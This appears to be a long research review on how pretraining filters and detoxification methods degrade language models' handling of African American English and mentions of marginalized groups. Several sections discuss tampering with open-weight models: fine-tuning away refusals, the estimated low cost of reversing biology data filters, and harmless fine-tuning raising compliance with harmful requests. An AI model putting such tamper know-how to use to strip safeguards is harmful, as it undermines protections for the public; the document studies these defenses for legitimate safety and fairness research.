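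The table also covers only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents labeled AAE, roughly a fifth. The others got the label because AAE was the most likely of the four options, even if its probability was below one half, and the speakers did not check any of them.

Wrong labels could make the 37% too high or too low. It would be too high if lists of rap songs contained more banned words than genuine AAE did. But the speakers' judgments suggest it is too low, because they found AAE more often in the text the blocklist removes than in the text it leaves. If 60% of the removed documents and 40% of the remaining ones were really AAE, for example, the blocklist would have removed about 47% of the genuine AAE.

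Another flaw probably inflates the estimate. The program identifies AAE by its vocabulary, some of which is on the blocklist. The "-a" variant of the n-word makes a page more likely to get the AAE label and also guarantees its removal. A family story in AAE without blocklisted words might get the white-aligned label and stay in the corpus, so neither team would have counted it as surviving AAE. The 37% therefore describes writing that resembles AAE on Twitter, and the rate for all AAE on the web could be lower.

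Deas and colleagues also ran a second program that detects 17 grammatical constructions, including habitual "be" and the zero copula. All of them became rarer after the blocklist was applied. The zero copula had been the most common, but it was far less common in the remaining text. The blocklist contains no grammar, so documents with the zero copula must have tended to contain banned words. Deas and colleagues suggest that filtering may therefore affect AAE speakers differently depending on their region and class. However, the second program examined only documents that the vocabulary-based program had picked out, so the grammar results help a little but don't remove the flaw.

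### Was the text worth keeping?

Some of the text that the blocklist removed would not have benefited AAE speakers. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the AAE texts remaining in C4 to be inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the blocklist.

Many texts were also poor examples of the dialect. Of the C4 texts with AAE features, 51% seemed unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a human. The rest included company accounts imitating AAE to sell things, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". At least 12% of the AAE documents in C4, and nearly 15% in the unfiltered version, shared a string of eight tokens with rap lyrics. Rap is an important part of Black culture, but a model that learned AAE mainly from lyrics would be a poor guide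 to how people speak it in everyday settings, such as with their doctors.

The judgments about what is appropriate are unreliable. Agreement among the three speakers was only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, where 0 is chance. The speakers were also judging what a model should write, and a model may need to read text it should never write. For example, a chatbot that avoids slurs still has to understand a user who quotes one when reporting abuse.

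The blocklist reduced the share of documents with the AAE label from about one in 880 to about one in 1,300, so AAE would have been scarce even without it. It was also scarce in the other corpora. The share of AAE documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which its makers had filtered relatively lightly, and was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages used as a baseline. Deas and colleagues conclude that where developers get their text may matter more than how they filter it.

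### Toxicity classifiers

Blocklists are crude. A toxicity classifier that scores whole sentences could in principle do better, and developers can adjust its cutoff. Soldaini and colleagues tried two cutoffs on their web text. The loose one removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and the strict one removed 29.1% to 34.9%. They then trained small language models on each version, and the models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests of things like common sense and school science. Soldaini and colleagues still chose the loose cutoff because they needed enough text, but they planned to be stricter in future versions.

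Using test results to decide how strictly to filter could be bad for dialects. Deas and colleagues point out that these tests are unlikely to contain much AAE. A developer who relied on them would see the benefits of a strict filter but not any damage to the model's handling of AAE.

Soldaini and colleagues checked their toxicity classifier for bias between varieties of English. They collected comments from Reddit forums about particular places, treated each forum as a sample of its country's English, and examined how often the classifier labeled the comments toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and name this check as a notable exception to a general lack of interest in the problem.

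The check is too coarse to settle the question for AAE, though. Forums about different countries differ in their topics and disputes as well as in their English, and they attract foreigners too. More importantly, comparing countries groups speakers of AAE and Mainstream English together as Americans, so rates could be equal across countries even if they differed widely between those two groups.

Deas and colleagues tested the Dolma classifier on AAE more directly, along with 15 other filters. They compared 235,490 RedPajama-v2 pages that the dialect program had labeled AAE, with a probability of at least 0.8, to an equal number of white-aligned pages. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including those for toxicity and language, were more likely to remove the AAE pages.

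That result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared average scores, and a lower average matters only if it makes more pages miss the cutoff. They also used the pages with the highest AAE probabilities, and in C4, native speakers found AAE least often in such pages. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" pages in this test were not AAE, and many may have been lists of song titles that a quality filter should remove.

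A second experiment used sources that are easier to identify, namely tweets, rap lyrics, and transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. This is good news, since the conversations are the closest to everyday speech. But Deas and colleagues had no matching conversations in Mainstream English, so the experiment can't show whether the filters would treat the two dialects equally.

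### Sentences about women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at which people a text mentions. They took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents, and used a program to find people's names. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Their category "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and calculated the share of mentions that each filter removed.

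| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| A list of hate terms from Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, another toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
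| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group. Two of them removed mentions of women two to four times as often as mentions of men, while Perspective API removed mentions of each group at almost the same rate. A developer could reasonably conclude that a toxicity classifier with a high cutoff does little to reduce coverage of any of these groups.

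The C4 blocklist removed fewer mentions here than it removed documents in the audit by Dodge and colleagues, probably in part because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied it to sentences, so one banned word didn't remove a whole page. Its effect on women is still noticeable, and some of it comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed by the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five for Western women in the full samples. A developer may want to remove those sentences.

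Other matches were clearly mistakes. The most frequent matches for the C4 blocklist included "dick", which is also a man's name. The Hatebase list flagged "married to", "of white" and "slave", which histories of slavery need to use.

The two quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, and the one based on Reddit links removed mentions of Western men most of all. Filters therefore don't always remove marginalized groups the most. But Stranisci and Hardmeier warn against treating this as a side effect of safety filtering, because these classifiers barely filter out harmful text. The Wikipedia-based one kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, and the Reddit-based one kept 69%.

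The study covers people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, and much of the text that names them is probably news or reference writing. A gay teenager's blog or a conversation in AAE may not mention anyone famous. The low removal rates for toxicity classifiers here are therefore compatible with their high error rates on dialect and reclaimed slurs in studies of social media posts.

### Quality filters and the people who run websites

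In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to study whose sites the filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location, and took one other page at random from each site. They ran six quality filters and four language filters, which try to keep only English text. They did not study race or gender, because people seldom state these on such pages and guessing could produce errors.

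For most of the filters, Lucy and colleagues calculated the effect of removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. If a filter ignored occupation, every occupation would lose about 10%. One classifier, modeled on the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its references. It removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from realtors' sites. A classifier based on Wikipedia alone removed about 20% of the pages from dental assistants and from people who described themselves as "momma".

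The pages with high quality scores came from journalists, historians and composers. The classifiers' reference texts contain plenty of news, film and science but little about roof inspection, so the scores partly reflected a page's subject. Lucy and colleagues also found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although the relationship was small.

Nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can pay editors and individuals write more casually. For example, a set of rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. The organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Casual writing alone is therefore not enough to make a page fail. This is mildly reassuring for dialect speakers, but casual Mainstream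 English is a much easier case for the filters than African American English (AAE).

Other evidence suggests that social background does matter. Lucy and colleagues cite an earlier study of high school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to rate newspapers highly if they came from wealthier, better educated or urban areas. Because the study compared only school newspapers, the type of text was roughly constant, so a difference in subject is a less likely explanation than it is for home inspectors and historians.

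The language filters had a geographical bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained foreign names. The cutoff makes a large difference. Soldaini and colleagues kept any page with an English score of at least 0.5, and at that cutoff their filter recognized every document in a collection from nine countries as English. C4 used a different language-identification program and required a score of 0.99. A cutoff that strict could remove pages in an unfamiliar dialect before any toxicity filter ran, but neither study compared how language filters treat AAE and Mainstream English.

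### From missing text to a worse model

These audits mostly test one filter at a time, while developers usually apply several in a row. Soldaini and colleagues found that their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters removed mostly different text, so the losses added up. Small gaps between groups can also grow with each filter. If three independent filters each kept 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's, 73% of the first group's pages would remain, but only 51% of the second's.

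Researchers can't check whether this happens in most commercial models, because the companies don't release the data. Soldaini and colleagues note that OpenAI used word lists and classifiers to remove erotic content from GPT-4's pretraining data, the type of filtering that cut pages about gay people from C4. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports disclose less about filtering than those from a few years earlier, and that the reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering for harm. The audits therefore cover only open corpora, and current commercial filters may be better or worse. The audits also leave out filters against dangerous knowledge, such as the biological weapons filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which match very different words.

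A removal rate also doesn't measure how a model trained on the filtered text will behave. Dodge and colleagues predict that such models will perform poorly on writing by and about minorities, but they did not train any to test this. Soldaini and colleagues did train models with and without their toxicity filter, but they compared general performance, not performance across dialects.

There are reasonable arguments for and against the prediction. AAE was so rare in C4 to begin with that losing one AAE document could matter more than losing one of the hundreds of millions of Mainstream English documents the model trains on. But a model might learn the zero copula perfectly well from the documents that remain, and might even benefit from training on fewer advertisements that imitate AAE.

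## Controlled experiments on detoxified language models

In 2021, two teams tested how detoxifying a language model, which makes it less likely to write insults, slurs and threats, affects the way it handles different groups' language. Their models were plain text predictors with no safety training to tamper with or restore. But one of their detoxification methods, further training on approved text, resembles re-alignment, and another was a pretraining filter.

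### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

The closest precedent is *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). It applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with 345 million weights. All four relied on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had labeled as toxic or nontoxic.

Only one of the four methods changes the model's weights. It trains GPT-2 further on only nontoxic text, so that the model loses the ability to write abuse. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an earlier version that used about 150,000 web documents.

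PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, instead steers the model while it writes. It repeats these steps for every token:

1. GPT-2 reads the text so far and stores an internal state H.
2. A small classifier estimates from H how likely the text is to be nontoxic.
3. The program calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to H would raise that estimate fastest. It moves H a short way in that direction, usually three to ten times.
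4. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the altered state.

Each move is H ← H + α∇log p(nontoxic | H), apart from a scaling factor, where α is the step size. An extra term keeps the predictions close to the original model's, since without it the text soon stops making sense.

GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), uses a second, smaller language model that has learned to imitate both toxic and nontoxic text. For each candidate token x, it compares how well the two kinds of text would account for the sentence so far plus x. This gives a probability that the sentence is nontoxic, which then reweights GPT-2's own prediction:

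new p(x) ∝ p(x) × P(nontoxic | text so far, x)^ω

The exponent ω sets how strongly GeDi steers the output. Suppose the second model gives a sentence a 0.9 chance of being nontoxic if it continues with "is", and 0.6 if it drops the verb, as AAE allows. With ω at 0.3, GeDi lowers the odds of dropping the verb, relative to using "is", by about 11%. With ω at 30, it divides them by about 190,000. When ω is large, a modest bias in the second model can therefore almost eliminate a construction from the output.

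The simplest method has GPT-2 write ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

### Perplexity and paired tweets

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To test a model on an existing text, researchers look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. The loss is the quantity inside the outer brackets, and adding 0.7 to it roughly doubles the perplexity.

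The tweets came from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 2,019 tweets that a dialect program rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAE and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them in Mainstream English. Native AAE speakers checked 156 of the pairs and judged that the two versions had the same meaning in 90% of them.

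Xu and colleagues divided the perplexity on AAE tweets by the perplexity on their Mainstream English versions. Both versions have the same content, so the difficulty of the subject largely cancels out. If detoxification raised both perplexities by the same factor, the ratio wouldn't change. A rise in the ratio therefore measures how much more detoxification worsens the model on AAE than on Mainstream English. If the ratio goes from 3 to 6, for example, perplexity has grown by twice as large a factor for AAE.

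The ratio separates the effect of dialect from that of subject matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. In one pair, the Mainstream version begins "I walked up to this guy disrespecting a female". The AAE version has "sum" and "disrespectin", and uses the n-word where the Mainstream version has "guy". Groenwold and colleagues had told the translators to replace that word but to keep swearing that wasn't specific to AAE. Suppressing a single word can noticeably affect the result. In a 25-token tweet, dividing one token's probability by ten billion multiplies the perplexity by about 2.5.

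### A wider gap at higher strength

PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on nontoxic tweets in Mainstream English and by a factor of 4.3 on nontoxic tweets containing identity terms. Xu and colleagues found the identity-term tweets by searching for 26 words and had no paired translations of them, so some of the difference could come from what people were discussing. The words included "blacks" and "transgenders", which outsiders probably use more than members of those groups do, so the result for text that mentions a group may not hold for text its members write.

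The perplexity gap between African American English (AAE) and Mainstream English grew with the strength of detoxification. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on their Mainstream English translations. When the researchers strengthened GeDi's detoxification by raising ω, the ratio rose to almost 400. They report that the gap also widened for the other methods they measured this way.

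A model with a ratio of 400 would be useless to AAE speakers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a perplexity of about 50,000. At a ratio of 400, a model with a perplexity above 125 on Mainstream English would do worse than random guessing on AAE. No developer would knowingly release such a model, so the 400 is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size. GeDi's default strength of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison.

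The experiments also used Perspective API, which is biased against AAE, to decide which tweets were nontoxic. This filter probably kept only the mildest AAE tweets, so the results may understate how much detoxification worsens the models' handling of harmless AAE.

### Judging the continuations

Xu and colleagues also tested what the models write, which perplexity doesn't measure, by giving them the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 Mainstream English tweets. Crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2 and judged which was less toxic, more fluent, more on topic and closer in style to the prompt.

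Detoxification made the models less toxic but generally made their writing worse, and quality fell more after AAE prompts on all three measures. The largest loss was in staying on topic. Every method tended to change the subject after an AAE prompt, and crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after Mainstream ones. For example, GeDi continued the AAE version of the story about the disrespectful man with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

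With 50 prompts per dialect, the results for any one method are imprecise. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE may also misjudge what counts as fluent or in style, but they compared two continuations of the same prompt, so unfamiliarity with the dialect would affect their view of both. GPT-2 already wrote worse continuations for AAE, as Groenwold and colleagues found with a smaller version of the model. That gap is unlikely to explain the result, because the original GPT-2 was the baseline for each dialect.

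The topic results matter because a chatbot has to understand AAE to serve people who speak it, even if it never writes the dialect. High perplexity could mean only that a model is unlikely to produce AAE, which some developers might consider acceptable. Xu and colleagues argue that detoxified models also struggle to understand AAE, which would push speakers to switch to Mainstream English to get good service. They didn't test comprehension directly, for example with questions about a passage, but a model that strays from the topic only when the prompt is in AAE has probably missed some of the prompt's meaning.

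### Filtering before training

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a defense closer to today's data filters. They trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on C4, and others on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective API scored above a cutoff. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. All three are much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues say content moderation normally calls for.

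Each filter's effect was measured as the increase in loss on a given kind of text, compared with the unfiltered model. This excludes any gap that existed before filtering. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, a perplexity ratio of about 2.1. Filtering raised the loss for every group, but more for AAE tweets than for white-aligned tweets. The two sets of tweets were not translations of each other, so differences in subject could have contributed to the larger increase.

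Filtering also hurt performance more for some groups that the unfiltered model had handled as well as others, or better. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model's loss was almost the same for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) better than sentences about European Americans (3.68), yet filtering did the most damage to the sentences about Hispanic Americans.

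The strictest filter hurt performance in general, lowering accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of the harm could come from training on less text. A model trained on an equally small random sample of C4 would have helped separate that effect from the effect of what the filter removed. But Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the smaller datasets led to overfitting, and a shortage of text alone wouldn't obviously hurt performance on sentences about actresses more than on sentences about actors.

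They also checked whether both dialects benefited from the filter, by having the models continue tweets in each.

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Perspective API flags at least one of 25 continuations | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| | Strictest filter | 22% | 14% |
| Average toxicity according to people, from 0 to 1 | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
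| | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective API scored continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic both before and after filtering, but human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects. Each figure from the human ratings is based on 100 continuations and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the ratings may not reveal a small difference. The results still suggest that AAE speakers got at least as much protection from toxic replies as others, a benefit to weigh against the higher loss.

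The automatic scores became less reliable as filtering got stricter. Of the continuations that Perspective API flagged as toxic, 4.1% contained the word "gay" for the unfiltered model and 30.2% for the model with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. As filtering removes real abuse, text with identity terms makes up more of what the classifier still flags. A developer who kept trying to lower the score would therefore increasingly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

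### When perplexity misses the harm

Perplexity can't detect every kind of bias. Choosing the least toxic of ten outputs doesn't alter GPT-2's predictions, so Xu and colleagues had no separate perplexity result for that method. But the crowdworkers found that the outputs chosen this way changed the subject more after AAE prompts.

Welbl and colleagues proved a general version of this point. Imagine a filter that checks each finished text and almost always rejects those about women, accepting them only with probability ε. However biased the filter is, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most:

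−(1/n) ln ε

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.18, which raises perplexity by at most about 20%. The model would almost never produce a text about a woman, but the average would barely reflect this because the penalty applies once per text and is averaged over all the tokens. A small gap in perplexity therefore isn't evidence that a model is fair, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

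### Larger and later models

Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. In 2022, Wang, Ping and colleagues detoxified models with up to 530 billion weights in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. They had a model generate text, kept the half that Perspective API scored as least toxic, and trained the model further on that half. They tested the effect on different groups only for a model with 1.3 billion weights, using the same kind of Wikipedia sentences as Welbl and colleagues. Perplexity rose by about the same amount for sentences about men and women, and by about 9% for sentences about European Americans and 10% for sentences about Hispanic Americans.

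Those gaps are much smaller than the ones in GPT-2, and the method was also milder. It reduced the chance that at least one of 25 outputs was toxic from 59% to 37%, and raised perplexity by about one point. Wang and colleagues also tried DExperts, which steers a model by comparing a version trained on nontoxic text with one trained on toxic text. It reduced that chance to 18% but nearly doubled perplexity. They didn't repeat the group comparison with DExperts, and none of their tests covered AAE.

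*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) found that DExperts made GPT-2 less toxic but increased the bias in how its outputs portrayed different groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) replicated DExperts, still using the smallest version of GPT-2, and measured toxicity and speed but did not compare dialects.

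Newer models still have a dialect gap, but its cause is unclear. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given a passage in AAE, they favored continuations in Mainstream English. Multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody", was among the strongest triggers. This resembles the failure to match a prompt's style that Xu and colleagues saw. But the experiment didn't compare the models with versions that lacked safety training, so the preference could just as well come from pretraining or ordinary instruction training.

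### What could carry over to newer defenses

The effect of strength is the finding most likely to carry over to newer defenses, because their strength can also be adjusted. A developer can re-align a model on more examples or for longer, or make a data filter's cutoff stricter. The effect may not be as steep as in GeDi, where an exponent magnifies small differences in score. Wang and colleagues found that toxicity fell quickly at the start of further training with little loss of quality, but that later training reduced quality more. For their largest model, going from three passes through the data to five reduced the chance of toxic output only from 43% to 39%, while perplexity rose from 7.86 to 9.63. Their larger models also needed more training to detoxify. If re-alignment behaves similarly, a small amount might reduce quality only slightly for dialect speakers, while trying to remove the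 last few failures could reduce it much more.

Defenses that restore safety training could also depend on biased labels. Xu and colleagues blame the disparity on toxicity data in which AAE and identity terms appear too often under the toxic label, and argue that the choice of method matters less because several methods showed the same pattern. That is plausible, but they varied only the method and not the data, so the experiment doesn't prove that the labels were responsible. A more direct test would be to repeat one method with corrected labels and check whether the gap shrinks. If labels are the cause, re-alignment on requests for bomb instructions should harm AAE less than re-alignment on examples of hate speech, because dialect has little to do with whether a request is about bombs.

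Correct labels might not be enough, because further training can make a model worse at anything the new text leaves out. Wang and colleagues saw a general decline when they trained a model on nontoxic comments from another collection. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.18 to 11.51, compared with 10.40 after training on nontoxic web text, and the comments didn't reduce toxicity. Comments that contain little AAE could have similarly worsened GPT-2's handling of the dialect, even if every label had been right. The paired tweets don't rule this out, since the ratio removes the effect of moving from comments to Twitter only if that move hurts both dialects equally. The same could happen in re-alignment if all the safety examples are in Mainstream English.

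## Pretraining experiments: data filters as protection against tampering

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 to make a model less toxic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to protect models whose weights anyone can download. A user can fine-tune away such a model's refusals, but if the model never learned a subject, the user has to teach it, which takes suitable texts as well as computing time.

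### How the filter works

The filter was meant to remove specialist biology that could help someone plan an attack. It had to search about 410 million web documents, so it began with a test that took little compute. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects and then confirm that each term was relevant. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their labeled collection were in papers on those subjects. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and the test flagged as suspect any document that contained two or more of them.

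A classifier then estimates how likely each suspect document is to cover the unwanted subjects. It was trained on 198,184 examples, some labeled by experts and others by a language model.

The main experiments compared two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the data, but used the classifier on a final 50 billion tokens that included many scientific papers. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that portion, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter.

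O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each model. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the filtered subjects, where random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subjects, with the options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
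| Filtered subjects, without the options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models therefore knew much less about the unwanted subjects and about as much as before in general.

To tamper with the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, over 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models resisted tampering far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which in earlier studies had usually failed within several hundred updates. Much tampering is accidental, so it matters that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the competing safeguards.

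The filtered models could still answer questions about the unwanted subjects when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Training for 10,000 steps is also inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had the right texts could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the texts to be the main obstacle. The research collection they used, together with its test questions and a companion set on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

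### Who pays for the false positives?

The blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a labeled test set (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were unwanted, was 58% on a test set made up mostly of scientific papers and fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages.

Precision must be even lower on the web, because more than a third of the test documents covered the unwanted subjects and such documents are much rarer online. The classifier's training data allow a better estimate. A language model labeled about 75,000 pages that the blocklist had flagged in DCLM, the English web corpus used for pretraining, and judged 11% of them to be on the unwanted subjects. If those pages are typical, the strong filter removed about 30 million harmless documents from the pretraining data, nearly nine in ten of all the documents it removed.

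Another version of the filter supports the same conclusion. It removed a suspect document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be unwanted, and it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed. This isn't an independent check, because the classifier was trained partly on the same labels.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false positive rates are probably high. They list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering but don't break down their own removals by group.

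The paper does print a few randomly chosen documents that the filter, even with the classifier's help, removed from the final portion of the data. They include a study of blood samples from patients with hepatitis B, a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring.

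These mistakes come from a text's subject, unlike those of toxicity classifiers, which come from its grammar or from words that resemble insults. If this filter harms some groups more than others, it probably does so by removing texts about health. A random sample of 100 blocklist terms includes "elvitegravir", a drug for HIV, along with "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". In the United States, HIV is more common among gay and bisexual men and among Black Americans than in the general population, and hepatitis B is more common among immigrants from parts of Asia and Africa. A clinic's guide to HIV medicines might contain two listed terms, while its guide to knee pain would not. A model trained on the filtered data could then give worse answers about illnesses that are more common in these groups.

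The experiments did not test that hypothesis. Their main checks on harmless knowledge left out virology because it overlaps with the filtered subjects, so they would have missed much of any loss. DCLM and the filtering code are public, so other researchers could look for it.

Dialect might still matter when a page in African American English (AAE) is about health. The blocklist would treat such a page like its Mainstream English equivalent if both used the same medical terms, but the classifier might not. It was trained only on English, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it wrongly removed translation exercises. If unfamiliar language makes it more likely to remove a page, it could remove health advice in AAE more often than the same advice in Mainstream English. There is no evidence for or against this.

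The pretraining data would have contained few pages in African American English (AAE) to remove. AAE never made up more than about 0.18% of documents in the open corpora that Deas and colleagues counted, and DCLM is unlikely to contain much more, because it was also filtered with a quality classifier. A biology filter that removed AAE pages at its average rate would remove about one in twelve, whereas the C4 blocklist removed more than one in three pages labeled AAE.

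### Why toxic text is different

A filter for toxic text is much more likely to remove dialect and reclaimed slurs than a filter for specialist biology is. So it matters a lot whether toxicity filters also protect a model against tampering. The evidence so far suggests they don't do so reliably.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using classifiers based on labels from GPT-4. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of this text and gave each model the same safety training. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, a harmless form of tampering, and measured how often each complied with harmful requests.

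| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly less safe. The five-point difference between the two models could be partly chance, but an effective filter would have made the model much safer. The improvements came from adding text. Maini and colleagues reduced the figure further, to 8.4%, by also marking harmful passages during pretraining and steering the finished model away from text it associated with the mark.

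Those additions could also have drawbacks for marginalized groups. One page chosen for rewriting describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. Its opening mentions racism but leaves out the city, the year and the fact that the victims were Black, and it adds trees that weren't in the original. Rewriting the page is better than deleting it, as a plain filter would have done. But a model would learn Black history less precisely from many such conversations than from the original pages.

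A language model wrote the refusal examples by turning pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request. If the classifiers gave a harmless page about gay life one of those scores, the resulting dialogue could teach a model to refuse to discuss gay life. The system also used the higher of two classifiers' scores, to catch as much harmful content as possible. Maini and colleagues tested for over-refusal on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no increase, but they did not report results by group.

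Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further by adding toxic text. They trained billion-weight models, approximately, on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so a shortage of clean text couldn't explain the results. They then tried several ways to detoxify the models. The table shows the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection that includes abuse aimed at 13 demographic groups.

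| Detoxification method | Pretrained on C4 alone | Pretrained with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Strong steering of the model's internal activity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The models trained on 4chan text were more toxic than the C4 models at first but less toxic after every kind of treatment, probably because they had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the other way, which does less damage when that direction overlaps less with unrelated ideas. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general predictions more than the C4 model's. At a strength that harmed both about equally, the 4chan model was still clearly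 less toxic, with a score of 8.2 compared with 19.8 for the C4 model. The benefit from steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

This idea had some earlier support. According to Li and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

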